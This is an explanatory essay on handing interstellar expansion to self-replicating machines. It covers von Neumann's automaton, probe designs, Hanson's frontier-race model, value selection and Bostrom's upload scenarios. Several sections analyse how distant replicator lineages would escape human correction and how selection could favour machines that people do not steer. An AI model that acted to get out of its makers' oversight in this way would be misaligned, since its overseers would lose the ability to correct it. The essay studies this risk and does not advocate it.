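# Handing the expansion of civilisation to self-replicating machines, and the loss of human control over the long-run future

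## What it means to hand expansion to self-replicating machines

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or system of machines that can build working copies of itself from local materials. Researchers have written replicators in software since the 1950s and have built limited ones in hardware. From the 1970s onwards, several scientists proposed them as the cheapest way to explore and settle the galaxy. One machine would travel to another star, build more machines from the asteroids there, and launch those towards further stars. A probe is a replicator, or the seed of one, that someone sends to another star or galaxy. A lineage is all the copies that descend from one original replicator or founding group.

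Under this plan, machines would do most of the work of expansion, and people might lose control of it. Within a few million years, nearly every machine in a lineage would be thousands of light-years from Earth and many generations removed from any machine a human had inspected. One argument is that the long-run future would then belong to whichever machines spread best, whatever people had wanted. A rival argument is that the machines would keep their makers' goals almost perfectly, and the danger is that an early choice would become permanent. The dispute depends partly on how a machine copies itself, and the theory of that is older than the space age.

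### Von Neumann's automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to design machines complex enough to solve hard scientific problems. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-replicators, he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to do this. Copying alone did not interest him, since it happens even when a crystal grows. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describe his aim as finding the logical requirements for matter to evolve through inherited variation.

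Von Neumann had to solve an old puzzle about machines that copy themselves from a description. Such a machine must carry the description with it, so the description is part of the machine and must also describe itself, and so on without end. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out his solution as four parts: a constructor A, which builds any machine whose blueprint it receives; a copier B, which duplicates blueprints; a controller C, which runs A and B; and a blueprint f(A + B + C), which describes the first three parts but not itself. The controller first runs the copier to make a second blueprint. It then runs the constructor to build a second A + B + C and attaches the new blueprint to it. The result is a second complete machine, (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C).

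The regress never starts, because the machine uses the blueprint in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

Von Neumann then added a part, D, which can be any device. A machine with the blueprint f(A + B + C + D) makes a D every time it copies itself. For space industry, D might be a mine or a telescope, and in a probe it would presumably include whatever software holds the machine's goals. A change to a machine's blueprint passes to its descendants, and von Neumann showed that such changes could let offspring do more complex tasks than their parents.

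In von Neumann's informal version of the design, a machine floated in a "sea" of spare parts, picking them up one at a time, throwing back the wrong ones and joining the right ones. His rigorous version used a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states. A single machine with its blueprint would fill about 200,000 squares, and no one ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. With this work he answered the claim that machine reproduction is a contradiction, but he did not deal with fuel, energy or repair, and he assumed a ready supply of parts. A real replicator has to make its own parts and the tools that make them, a requirement engineers call closure.

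### Tipler's probes and the price of a copy

According to *More Recent Developments*, a later chapter of the same history, J. D. Bernal proposed self-reproducing spacecraft some fifty years before the physicist Frank Tipler took up the idea, and in 1974 Michael Arbib suggested machines that would reproduce each time they had travelled a set distance, so that an expanding sphere of them would never thin out. In 1980 Tipler combined the idea with von Neumann's constructor to argue that no other intelligent species exists in the galaxy, because if one did, its probes would already be here. That conclusion is still disputed, but the method of travel does not depend on it.

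*Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) restates the method, describing a probe that takes 40,000 years to reach the nearest star with present-day rockets, makes several copies of itself from asteroid material and sends them on. Tipler estimates that such probes would reach every star system in the galaxy in 100 million years, or in a few million if they travelled at a tenth of the speed of light. The first figure looks too low. At 40,000 years for about four light-years, a probe would need roughly a billion years to cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years. The astronomer Jason Wright's estimate, reported by Centauri Dreams, is up to two billion years at the speed of the Voyager spacecraft. Tipler's 1980 paper, discussed in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?*, put the time at about 300 million years. The estimate for the faster probes is more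 plausible, and even two billion years is a small part of the galaxy's age.

The economic point matters more here than the timetable. Putting an ordinary probe around each of 100 billion stars requires building 100 billion probes. With replicators, the launching civilisation builds a few, enough to be confident that one succeeds, and the rest follow, in Tipler's words, "with no further expense to the original species." The argument depends on the replicators building their copies from local materials, so that the sender pays to accelerate a seed but not the far larger mass of machinery that grows from it.

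Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, calculated the same effect for the Moon in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016). He assumed a launch cost of $2 million per kilogram to the lunar surface, so a one-tonne seed factory would cost $2 billion to deliver. If each machine makes two copies per generation and keeps working, the population after n generations is (1 + 2)ⁿ. It passes 1,000 in the seventh generation, bringing the delivery cost per kilogram of machinery below $2,000, and a million in the thirteenth, bringing it below $2. These figures leave out design, supervision and failed copies, so they are a lower bound on the true cost, but it is hard to dispute that the cost per kilogram falls as the machines multiply.

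Ellery calculates that 24 generations would be enough for the whole galaxy and would leave 424 billion probes, as Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) reports. That total results if each probe builds three daughters, since 1 + 3 + 9 and so on up to 3²⁴ is about 424 billion. The calculation gives the number of machines but little information about distance. Twenty-four hops span the galaxy only if they average about 4,000 light-years each, and probes that always moved to a neighbouring star would need thousands of generations.

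Sergey Ivliev's preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) starts from the premise that a civilisation can expand without settlers or crewed starships once it can run autonomous industry away from its home planet. He estimates that it could fill its reachable neighbourhood in about ten million years. People who want the galaxy settled would have a strong reason to let machines do it.

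### How far the engineering has got

The most thorough design study is still NASA's from the summer of 1980, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). It proposed a factory on the Moon that would grow from a 100-ton seed, using only lunar materials and established processing methods, and then build more factories. The team treated closure as the central engineering problem and proposed to find the gaps one by one and change the design to remove each one. NASA did not pursue the project.

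In the same year, *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) described an interstellar version. Robert Freitas scaled up an existing starship study into a vehicle he called REPRO, with a fuelled mass of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fusion fuel. It would cruise at 12 per cent of the speed of light, brake into orbit around a moon of a giant planet, and land a seed of 443 tonnes, about one part in 24,000 of the launch mass. The seed would grow into a factory that built one new REPRO every 500 years, using fuel from the giant planet's atmosphere. Freitas said the design was meant to show that such a probe was plausible and was not a blueprint.

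More recent proposals start smaller. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2013), Philip Metzger and colleagues modelled a lunar industry that begins with machines controlled remotely from Earth and makes more of its own parts with each generation. In the model's fast case, people launch 41 tonnes in all and end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots. Metzger and colleagues call for further analysis of these modelled results.

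Existing hardware lags far behind. Laboratories have made robotic modules that assemble copies of themselves, but only from ready-made units and in specialised surroundings. Around 2020, *More Recent Developments* judged that 3D printers could not yet produce a complete robot unaided, including its electronics, motors and power source. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, reports 3D-printed electric motors, which he thinks could be made from lunar or asteroid material, and a plan for printing the circuits of a neural network. A machine that turns rock into a copy of itself would need both and a great deal else. Centauri Dreams calls his claim that such probes are imminent a matter for debate. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, still describes replication as a near-term capability, and adds that a probe would need artificial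 intelligence capable enough to run it yet constrained from doing harm.

### When copying turns into selection

Selection is the process by which types that leave more copies become a larger share of the population. It needs three conditions, each of which has a clear equivalent in a machine.

The first condition is variation among the machines. One may build faster, launch more daughters, skip more safety checks or keep less material back for human use. The second condition is inheritance. In von Neumann's design, a probe with a bent arm need not have descendants with bent arms, because the blueprint does not record the damage. But if the copier miscopies a line of the blueprint while the constructor works from the original, the daughter has a normal body and a changed blueprint. The change first shows in the granddaughter, and every descendant after that has it. The third condition is a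 difference in copying success, which for probes means more daughters per century, earlier arrival at the next star or fewer losses on the way.

Tierra, a software world that the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s, met all three. Its programs competed for the memory and processor time they needed to copy themselves, and the copying introduced some errors. Faster copiers took over, and parasites appeared that could reproduce only by using their neighbours' code. Tierra is good evidence that selection follows once the conditions hold, but it does not show whether engineers who wanted exact copies would allow the variation. Artificial systems of this kind also tend to settle into a stable state after an early burst of novelty, and none has kept producing new forms the way life has.

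Some variation may be hard to exclude. In a passage that *More Recent Developments* quotes, Freitas and Gilbreath argue that a machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings probably needs some ability to reprogram itself. The two main camps disagree on the factual question of whether that ability, or plain copying errors, would produce drift (a change over time in the goals a lineage pursues).

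Selection can also act between lineages that differed at launch, even if no machine ever mutates. Suppose that two founders send out replicators that copy themselves perfectly for ever. One founder's machines each make one copy every 500 years, the rate in Freitas's design, and the other's make two. After ten cycles the first lineage has 2¹⁰ machines, or 1,024, and the second has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which is 98 per cent of the total. If the first lineage is slower because its founder told it to leave half of every star system untouched, only 2 per cent of all the machines now follow that instruction. The example assumes unlimited material, and the result would be different if the slower lineage could hold on to enough territory before the stars ran out.

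Flawless engineering would therefore prevent selection among variants within a lineage, but not selection between lineages. When new variants take over within a lineage, goals that nobody chose may shape the future. When one faithful lineage outgrows another, somebody did choose the goals that prevail, though most people might not have picked them.

### Distance and correction

Humans can have two kinds of control over the machines. Steering is the continuing power to correct them, and authorship is having set their goals once, at the start. The plan for NASA's lunar factory included both. Its designers meant to improve and reorganise each new factory from Earth, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists an option in which workers on Earth control the operations directly and supply much of the information for each copy. This is practical because a radio signal takes only about two and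 a half seconds to reach the Moon and return. Each of Freitas's interstellar probes, by contrast, was to become an "independent agent".

Makers have less control over machines that are farther away, because no signal travels faster than light. If a machine 10 light-years away reports a fault, its makers' reply arrives 20 years after the machine sent the report. At 50,000 light-years, about half the width of the galaxy, the exchange takes 100,000 years, many times longer than recorded history.

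The delay matters more the faster the machines copy themselves. If they copy themselves once every 500 years, a 20-year exchange of messages leaves ample time to catch a faulty probe before it reproduces. At 250 light-years the exchange takes as long as one copying cycle, and at 50,000 light-years the machines go through 200 cycles before an answer can arrive. Ellery assumes that copying takes a few years at most, in which case a fault can spread before a correction arrives even at the nearest star.

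The faster a probe travels, the longer a correction takes to reach it. Suppose engineers discover a flaw a hundred years after launch and radio a correction at once. The signal would reach a probe moving at 10 per cent of the speed of light in about 11 years, but would take 9,900 years to reach one moving at 99 per cent.

People could still have some influence over distant machines despite the delay. Tipler argued in 1980 that a von Neumann machine "cannot become obsolete", because its owners can radio it the design of any new device, and Ellery makes the same point about upgrades. But an upgrade works only if the machine still accepts instructions and the sender has correctly guessed what it will need when the message arrives. Freitas and Merkle wanted stricter control, with people retaining their hold on the machines' control system or raw materials, and would have outlawed replicators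 that are not inherently safe. For a probe, that might mean waiting for permission from home before every copy. The wait would add 20 years to each cycle at 10 light-years and 100,000 years at 50,000 light-years. A lineage without the rule would therefore spread much faster than one with it, so selection may favour machines that people do not steer.

Tipler accepted the loss of control. He held that the speed of light makes a government of the galaxy impossible, and he answered the fear of runaway probes by pointing out that biological descendants would escape control too, and would not remain *Homo sapiens* anyway. That is a fair reply to anyone who would send human settlers instead, since they would be just as hard to correct. But it overlooks that a probe's designers would have to write its goals, which parents do not do for their remote descendants, and that a blueprint might carry those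 goals unchanged for a very long time.

### The argument in premises

The case for thinking that people would lose the long-run future in this way comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. People delegate expansion to replicators.
2. The copies come to differ from one another, or the founding machines differed from the start.
3. Descendants inherit the differences.
4. The differences affect how well a lineage spreads.
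5. Nobody can correct the result.

Therefore what spreads best, and not what people chose, fills the future.

The first premise has had critics since 1983, when Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler that nobody sensible would build such probes because they are too much like viruses, as Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* recounts. The usual answer is that a single launch is enough, so restraint works only if everyone exercises it. The second premise gives two alternatives, and perfect copying rules out only one of them. The fifth premise is only about steering, and authorship could continue after steering is lost.

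The argument also needs two missing premises: that there is enough room and time for better spreaders to crowd out the rest, and that the best spreader is not what people would have chosen anyway. If a founder built the fastest possible machines and gave them goals that everyone shared, all five existing premises would be true but the conclusion would be false.

The main views on the subject differ over these premises. The economist Robin Hanson's model uses all five and relies most on the fourth, because the fastest lineages are the first to reach the frontier, the outer edge of settlement, where unclaimed stars go to whoever arrives. Those who fear that competition in general escapes human choice accept the first four premises but treat the fifth as conditional, because a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest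 level, might be able to stop the process. Those who expect replicators to fix their makers' goals in place deny that copies must ever differ. They worry about lock-in, a state in which some important feature of civilisation, such as its goals or rulers, stays the same for a very long time. Advocates of delaying or limiting expansion want to keep the first premise false, at least until people better understand what they would be launching. Defenders of succession by machines can accept every premise and the conclusion, and deny only that the outcome would be a loss.

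## The view that the fastest settlers determine who inherits the future

In the early 1980s several astronomers argued that selection would fill the galaxy with peaceful civilisations. Carl Sagan and William Newman reasoned in 1983 that aggressive societies would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could spread far. A year later Michael Papagiannis predicted that only societies that gave up material growth would survive. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, sought to replace such intuitions with formal economics. In his model selection has the opposite effect, and the settlers farthest from home are those who valued arriving first above everything else.

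### What the model assumes

Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. Probes, which he calls seeds, grow into colonies that launch more probes. The settlers could be people, machines or anything else that passes its habits on to its descendants. Self-replicating machines fit the model well, since copying a blueprint probably preserves habits more reliably than raising children does.

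Most of the results assume that the settlers' values differ or can change, that each colony is free to act on its own, and that the process has gone on long enough for the fastest settlers to get well ahead of the rest. They also assume that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so a star belongs to whoever lands first. Hanson leaves out property rights because a frontier probe may move at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and it is hard to see how any authority could police it.

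He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, which he thinks plausible once physics is well understood and engineers have explored most possible designs. This assumption matters a great deal because, if technology were still improving, a lineage could gain by waiting. Suppose one lineage sets out at 20 per cent of the speed of light while another spends a century at home and finds a way to travel at 30 per cent. The second would overtake the first 200 years after its own departure.

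In the basic model, identical stars are spread evenly through a uniform medium. Hanson later lets the stars differ in quality and finds that most of his results still hold.

### The rule for the frontier

The central quantity in the model is G, the number of probes from one colony that can be expected to survive the journey to another star:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v, h) × A(bx))

The symbols have these meanings:

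- x is the distance of one hop and v is the speed of the probe, so x/v is the time in flight.
- T is the length of a generation, from one landing to the next. T − x/v is therefore the time a colony spends at its star before it launches.
- R is the stock of resources that the colony has built up in that time, after paying for its launching equipment.
- h is the hardness of a probe, meaning its ability to survive the hazards of the flight.
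- C(v, h) is the cost of building and launching one more probe of that speed and hardness.
- b sets the rate at which the journey destroys probes, which depends on their speed and hardness.
- A(bx) is the number of probes a colony must launch for one to survive the hop, on average.

Dividing R by C gives the number of probes the colony can build, and dividing that by A gives the number that arrive. At the edge of settlement, every surviving probe finds an unclaimed star, so G is also the colony's expected number of successors.

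The frontier moves a distance x in each generation of length T, so its speed is x/T. Under Hanson's rule, settlers at a stable frontier choose x, T, v and h to maximise x/T, subject to G being at least 1. Selection produces this behaviour without anyone having to impose it.

Suppose G is 2 at the apparent frontier, so each colony there has two successors. One colony could launch a little earlier, with fewer probes, and still have more than one successor. Its descendants would multiply as they pulled ahead of everyone else, and eventually there would be enough of them to form a new frontier farther out. The same can happen whenever G is above 1, and a lineage with G below 1 dies out. A stable frontier therefore has G equal to 1, which means that on average only one of the probes launched from each star survives to settle another.

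Colonies at such a frontier may still grow enormously. A colony might build a trillion probes, provided that the journey destroys all but one of them. According to the result, settlers at the frontier use all of their surplus to keep up.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, every hop is 10 light-years and every probe travels at half the speed of light (0.5c), so each flight takes 20 years. One probe in eight survives. A new colony has the resources to build one probe immediately, and the number it can build doubles every 10 years. The colony's only choice is how long to wait before launching.

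| Years at each star | Probes launched | Expected successors (G) | Years per generation | Speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.25c |
| 30 | 8 | 1 | 50 | 0.2c |
| 40 | 16 | 2 | 60 | 0.167c |
| 60 | 64 | 8 | 80 | 0.125c |

A lineage that leaves each star after 20 years moves fastest but halves in number each generation, so after ten generations only about one colony remains for every thousand at the start. Leaving after 30 years is the fastest strategy that lasts. A lineage that waits 60 years gets eight surviving probes from every star but falls steadily behind.

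After 1,000 years the faster lineage has made 20 hops and reached 200 light-years from home. The patient lineage has made 12 hops, reached 120 light-years, and is still building for its next launch. Nearly four-fifths of the volume within 200 light-years of home lies beyond the patient lineage's outermost colony, and any settlers there belong to the faster lineage.

Closer to home, the result depends on whether any of the faster settlers stay behind. With G equal to 1, each founding line of the faster lineage settles only one new star per generation, or 20 in 1,000 years. The patient lineage could in principle have 8¹², or 69 billion, successors in its twelfth generation alone, far more than there are stars within 120 light-years. If the faster settlers all move on, the patient ones take nearly every star out to that distance. But if some of the faster settlers stay and multiply, they have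 a head start of three years for every light-year from home, or 360 years at 120 light-years.

The example treats the frontier as flat, but a real one would be roughly a sphere, so the number of colonies would have to grow to cover it. At 100 light-years from home, the next generation must cover a surface 21 per cent larger, so colonies there must stay nearly three years longer and the advance slows to 0.19c. With this correction, the faster lineage is still well ahead, reaching a little over 180 light-years in 1,000 years. The correction shrinks as the sphere grows.

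In the full model, settlers also choose how tough to make their probes. If flight destroys probes at a steady rate per light-year, doubling their hardness replaces A with its square root. In the example, A would fall from 8 to about 2.8, so a colony could spend up to 2.8 times the resources on each probe and be no worse off. When losses are heavy, much larger increases in spending per probe are worthwhile. As Hanson puts it, a trillion ordinary probes are worth a million that are twice as hard, or a thousand that are twice as hard again.

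He also finds that, with a steady rate of loss, frontier settlers should wait to launch until growth at their star has begun to slow. If the first settlers did the same, they would leave the solar system in earnest only after economic growth there had begun to slow.

### Behind the frontier

Most of the settled universe will eventually lie far behind the frontier, so the fate of those who fall behind matters more than the race itself. Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences and works out the value to them of landing at a particular place and time. If U is that value, then

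U = G × Q × U′

where Q is the chance that a surviving probe finds its star unclaimed and U′ is the value of the next landing. Colonies choose the flight plan that makes the product largest. At the frontier Q is 1, and behind it Q falls as the stars fill up.

Settlers who fall behind stay longer at each star but keep chasing the frontier. Each generation is larger than the last and, on average, further behind. Settlers will not accept colony growth below a certain rate, so they pass over resources that take a long time to exploit. Once a launch has used up the best material at a star, anyone still there wants to leave as soon as possible. The region behind the frontier is quiet, with few inhabitants and much untouched matter and starlight.

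Hanson thought this might explain why the sky looks unused. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepts less than one per cent of each star's light. An alien frontier could have passed long ago, taking whatever supported rapid growth and leaving the rest, though an empty galaxy would explain the unused starlight just as well. The frontier explanation can be tested by looking for a wall of activity at some distance, a local shortage of fast-growth resources, and debris from mines, launchers and failed probes. Nobody had observed any of these when Hanson wrote, and he did not claim that anyone had looked hard enough to rule them out.

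The idea that settlers would abandon the interior also depends heavily on the assumption that those who fall behind never lose interest in the race. Hanson names as perhaps his most serious omission slower waves of settlers with different preferences, who could follow the first wave and use what it had ignored. He calculates that a second wave from the same origin would reach less than half the volume of the first if it moved at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed. The patient lineage in the example moves at 62.5 per cent of that speed and would reach about a quarter of the volume, though it might use that quarter much more fully.

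The paper's title suggests that the race would burn most of the resources it reached, but the model doesn't estimate the share consumed. That share depends on how competitors win stars. Suppose that two powers each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second, identical one, which they divide in proportion to what each has spent. Each does best by spending half of what it owns, and each then receives half of the new galaxy, which they could have agreed to without spending anything. If the contest depends on speed alone, the waste may be much smaller, because near the speed of light extra energy adds very little speed. Reaching 99 per cent of the speed of light takes nearly five times as much energy as reaching 90 per cent. Settlers at the frontier could spend their entire surplus on the race and still leave most of the galaxy's energy unused, provided that energy took too long to extract.

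### Coordination before the race, and settlers who stay put

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described how people might prevent the race. He imagined a strong central government that lasted a million years and ensured that all colonists had nearly the same personality. Each colonist would work to stop neighbours and descendants from departing from it. Such a government would be a singleton, and if the shared personality preferred slow settlement, settlement would be slow.

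The opportunity to coordinate would last only for a limited period, which Hanson calls the crucial era. It begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing fast, a group that leaves against the wishes of most others can expect richer and better-equipped pursuers to set out later and overrun it. As growth near Earth slows, pursuit gets harder, and once enough different groups are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home can no longer affect them.

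With the numbers from the earlier example, a frontier moving at 0.2c reaches 100 light-years from home in year 500. A pursuing probe that leaves home in year 300 and flies there without stopping arrives in the same year. But if one probe in eight survives every 10 light-years, its chance of surviving the whole flight is about one in a billion. If the home economy kept doubling every 10 years, it could build a billion probes by year 300, so one should arrive. If growth had stopped in year 200, it could build only about a million, with about a one-in-a-thousand chance that any would arrive. Pursuers who stopped on the way to build more probes could advance no faster than the frontier.

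In Hanson's account, the frontier's inhabitants spend little on luxuries, neglect the long-term condition of the stars they use, and live about as hard a life as most wild animals do. He says they could still find value and happiness in such a life, and that he means neither to praise nor to condemn this future. Some might form long corridors of allied colonies, which he calls threads, to keep outsiders away and avoid sending two probes to the same star.

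His picture of the interior differs greatly from the one in the 1998 paper. Colonies that have fallen far behind the frontier can sometimes divert a tiny fraction of their lineage's resources to settlers who stay put. The lineage can still keep up with the frontier for a long time, so selection works against this only weakly. A few such settlers could fill the interior by developing their own star and then sending probes to the deserted ones nearby. Hanson assumes that defending a developed star takes far fewer resources than conquering it, in which case the first to stay could hold it indefinitely.

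The population of the interior would then depend on which lineages had passed through on the frontier and how many settlers each had left behind. Because selection does so little to shape how many settlers stay, Hanson says that their habits could be somewhat arbitrary. This weakens the link between speed and inheritance. A lineage must be fast to have descendants in a distant region, but the competition for speed may have little influence on what those descendants do there. A founder who wanted the interior to serve human purposes could in principle build fast machines and have them leave caretakers behind without slowing the expansion much. If the machines copied themselves faithfully, the founder would shape the interior's future without continuing to control them.

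Hanson saw at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. He says the method works only if colonists vary enough in personality, personality is stable enough from one generation to the next, and there are enough generations. If replicators copy themselves faithfully, all the variation would have to come from the founders. The number of generations depends on engineering, because the 2008 model assumes that probes cannot reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage and that the fastest way to go very far is to stop often.

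### From fast settlement to the settlers' values

The model determines how long frontier colonies stay, how far their probes fly and what resources they use, but it does much less to explain why they behave that way. A lineage that wanted only to spread and a lineage that wanted to fill the stars with happy people could choose identical values of x, T, v and h, and selection would then favour neither. Carl Shulman made this point in a 2012 reply to Hanson. Hanson himself says it is hard to predict what kinds of minds frontier settlers would have.

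Cato Unbound (2014) reproduces an exchange in which Hanson wrote that the environment where an alien species first evolved would matter little to aliens a million or a billion years more advanced than humans. Barkow replied that selection changes a species, not time alone, and that when something works very well there is no pressure to change it, which is why sharks have lasted 450 million years. For replicators, this supports Hanson's claim about behaviour but not necessarily about goals. If a founding machine already settles space about as fast as physics allows, selection will tend to preserve its design, along with any goals that do not slow it down.

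In *What values will control the Future?*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Buhler (2023) examined which goals slow a lineage down. His "grabby values selection thesis" is that some values favour expansion more than others, so that, other things being equal, the civilisations that control the most resources will tend to hold the values that favour it more. Someone who values spreading for its own sake will probably settle more of space than someone who worries about polluting it.

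Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. He expects selection within a civilisation to matter far more, because there is more room for it, unless an early lock-in of values stops it and leaves only selection between civilisations. He regards the thesis itself as almost trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect would be. His main doubt is the one Shulman raised, that groups with quite different aims could all give priority to settling and pursue those aims later.

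### Concern for suffering

Buhler argues that at least one value would be hard to postpone in this way. He compares two groups that compete for the same territory. Both want to create as much of what they value as they can, but only one also minds suffering. Suppose that group estimates that settling space at full speed would cause 2 units of suffering for every 10 units of value. Buhler calls this ratio, 2/10, the group's disvalue penalty. The group counts a net gain of 8 units where the indifferent group counts 10, so it has a reason to spend time and resources on finding a safer way to settle. The indifferent group has no such reason and gets ahead.

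Buhler argues that the concerned group would have to take some precautions during the race, rather than leave suffering to be dealt with after it had won. It has to think about how to avoid a terrible conflict before it meets its rivals. If some of the computing processes that run the expansion can suffer, they would suffer during the race. And if someone corrupts the group's goals along the way, the result could be a future close to what it wanted but full of suffering, so the group has more to lose than its competitors and more reason to guard against such errors early. Members who joined the indifferent group to make it more careful would slow it down and tend to lose influence.

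Whether these precautions would matter in Hanson's model depends on whether they delay a lineage once or in every generation. In the example above, a single pause of 100 years before the first launch leaves a lineage 20 light-years behind at every later date, and its rivals will already have taken some of the best stars on its path. A check that adds three years to every generation cuts its speed from 0.2c to about 0.19c. That puts it 11 light-years behind after 1,000 years and more than 1,100 behind after 100,000.

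One of Buhler's cases is handling conflict, which engineers could work out once before launch and then copy into every probe with almost no extra time or resources. Another is monitoring computing processes, which might take time and resources at every new colony. His conclusion therefore also requires that concern for suffering keeps slowing a lineage after its founders have finished planning. He gives some reasons to expect this but doesn't estimate how much it would slow the lineage.

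One reader who commented on the posts thought that selection towards expansionist values needs many different agents competing over a long period, and that the present contest to control AGI provides only weak selection pressure. Buhler replied that the competition he had in mind had barely begun, because nobody was yet racing to settle space. Another reader suggested that very good propulsion would let even half-hearted expansionists travel at close to the speed of light, leaving enthusiasts little advantage. That objection is strong if probes spend nearly all their time in flight, but weaker if they spend decades at each star, as in the example, where a faster probe would not shorten the 30 years of building.

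A more basic criticism was that Buhler had generalised from the frontier to the whole civilisation. The selection Hanson describes acts at the frontier, but most of the population will eventually live in the interior. They will be descended from fast settlers but no longer under the same pressure. A civilisation also cannot put its whole surplus into expansion if its members are using it to compete with one another. The same critic argued that if values never drift, most members would be only about as expansionist as the most expansionist of the founders, which might not be very expansionist. This seems right for faithful replicators, and it means that who the founders are matters more than how long the race lasts.

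Some readers also argued that concern for others might help a lineage. One pointed to religious communities, which spend heavily on worship yet appear to have more children, though he cited no data. Another drew on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a society can keep creating knowledge only if it tolerates criticism and corrects its errors. This reader suggested that such a society would also make moral progress. Deutsch's argument would matter most before launch, while there are still better probes to invent. By the time Hanson's model applies, technology has stopped improving, and a lineage that no longer values criticism could copy what others had discovered.

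### Selection before the first launch

Competition on Earth may narrow the range of values long before anyone builds an interstellar probe. An intelligent species can shut out later ones by occupying the best habitats first. Regions with large populations, good farmland and easy transport have often come to dominate others, as have states that industrialised early. Companies that sell digital products that cost very little to copy can grow fast enough to pay for the computing power that advanced AI needs. Within those companies and the governments that oversee them, a fairly small number of people may shape the systems that eventually settle space. As a rough guess, that number could be about ten if development is centralised and perhaps 10,000 if it is not.

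If this is right, the founders of the first lineages would probably be more competitive, wealthier and more interested in technology than most people, and they might already favour rapid expansion. But the qualities needed to win these contests sometimes differ from one to the next, and some contests reward cooperation. A company needs many people to work together, and states that handle conflict badly may not survive long enough to launch anything.

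Sagan and Newman claimed that only peaceful societies would last long enough to settle the galaxy. A weaker version of their argument applies here. A civilisation has to avoid destroying itself before it can launch, which favours those that can restrain themselves at home. But a society cautious enough to survive its own weapons could still send out the fastest replicators it could build.

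## The view that competition escapes human choice unless someone can stop it

Hanson's race requires a frontier in space. According to a more general argument, once minds or machines can copy themselves freely, competition between the copies will determine what they are like, whatever people would have preferred. This could happen on a single planet, long before anyone launches a probe.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably go on producing good things because it has already produced consciousness, language and, lately, great prosperity. He thinks this record may owe much to luck. If life had died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining 0.1 per cent would still look back on an unbroken run of progress. Even if the rise of intelligent life was almost inevitable,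 the trend could still turn for the worse, though Bostrom sees no strong reason to think it will or will not. He describes two ways in which life could grow ever more complex and productive while everything people value disappears.

### Minds without owners, and work without rest

Both scenarios involve mind uploading, a hypothetical technique in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer. An upload would be a software replicator, a program that can copy itself.

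In the first scenario, uploads start to rent mental functions from one another. An upload that used to do its own accounts hires an arithmetic module, then a language module, and finally an executive module that studies its goals and manages its affairs. Modules built to a common standard work together better and earn more, so they spread. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose out over time. The economy may end up consisting of modules and colonies of modules, some far cleverer than any person but none conscious. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". He would not object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered.

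In the second scenario the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help an upload earn enough to support itself. The fittest upload might be one that works without pause to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom doubts that music or wit would survive among uploads as proof of quality. The hope that they might rests on the effort that animals and people have always put into display. A peacock's tail, for example, is useful to its owner because only a healthy bird can grow one. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would give better proof than a poem. And some extravagant displays have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl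 chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

The first scenario rests on two guesses, that minds work more efficiently when split into modules and that the modules can function without consciousness. Bostrom admits that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, in which case human-sized minds could remain the most efficient unit. The second scenario is easier to believe because it requires only that rest and play use more resources than they bring in.

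### Why the last two centuries may mislead

Living standards have risen enormously since Thomas Malthus argued, around 1800, that population growth would keep most people poor. Bostrom attributes this rise to two limits on population growth that technology could remove.

The first limit on this competition is that few people want as many descendants as possible. A man who did would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, and hardly any man does. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and for raising children, but contraception lets them satisfy both desires and still leave few descendants. Human preferences are therefore out of evolutionary equilibrium. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, Bostrom expects that selection would bring preferences into equilibrium, perhaps by spreading an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might do so sooner. He cites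 the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children each on average.

The second brake is biology, since a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes about fifteen years to mature. An upload could copy itself in moments, and the copy would be an adult from the start. Such fast copying would soon weaken the first brake too. Suppose one upload in a million copies itself every year, all its copies do the same, and the other uploads never copy themselves. After 20 years, its descendants would be the majority.

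### Copies against territory

Expansion into space would not relieve the pressure on resources for long. If settlers moved outwards in every direction at the speed of light, they would occupy a sphere whose radius grew in proportion to time, t. They would gain new resources at its surface at a rate proportional to t², as Bostrom notes, so the total would grow with t³. Unlimited copying would make the population grow exponentially, which is eventually faster than any power of t, so demand for resources would outgrow the supply.

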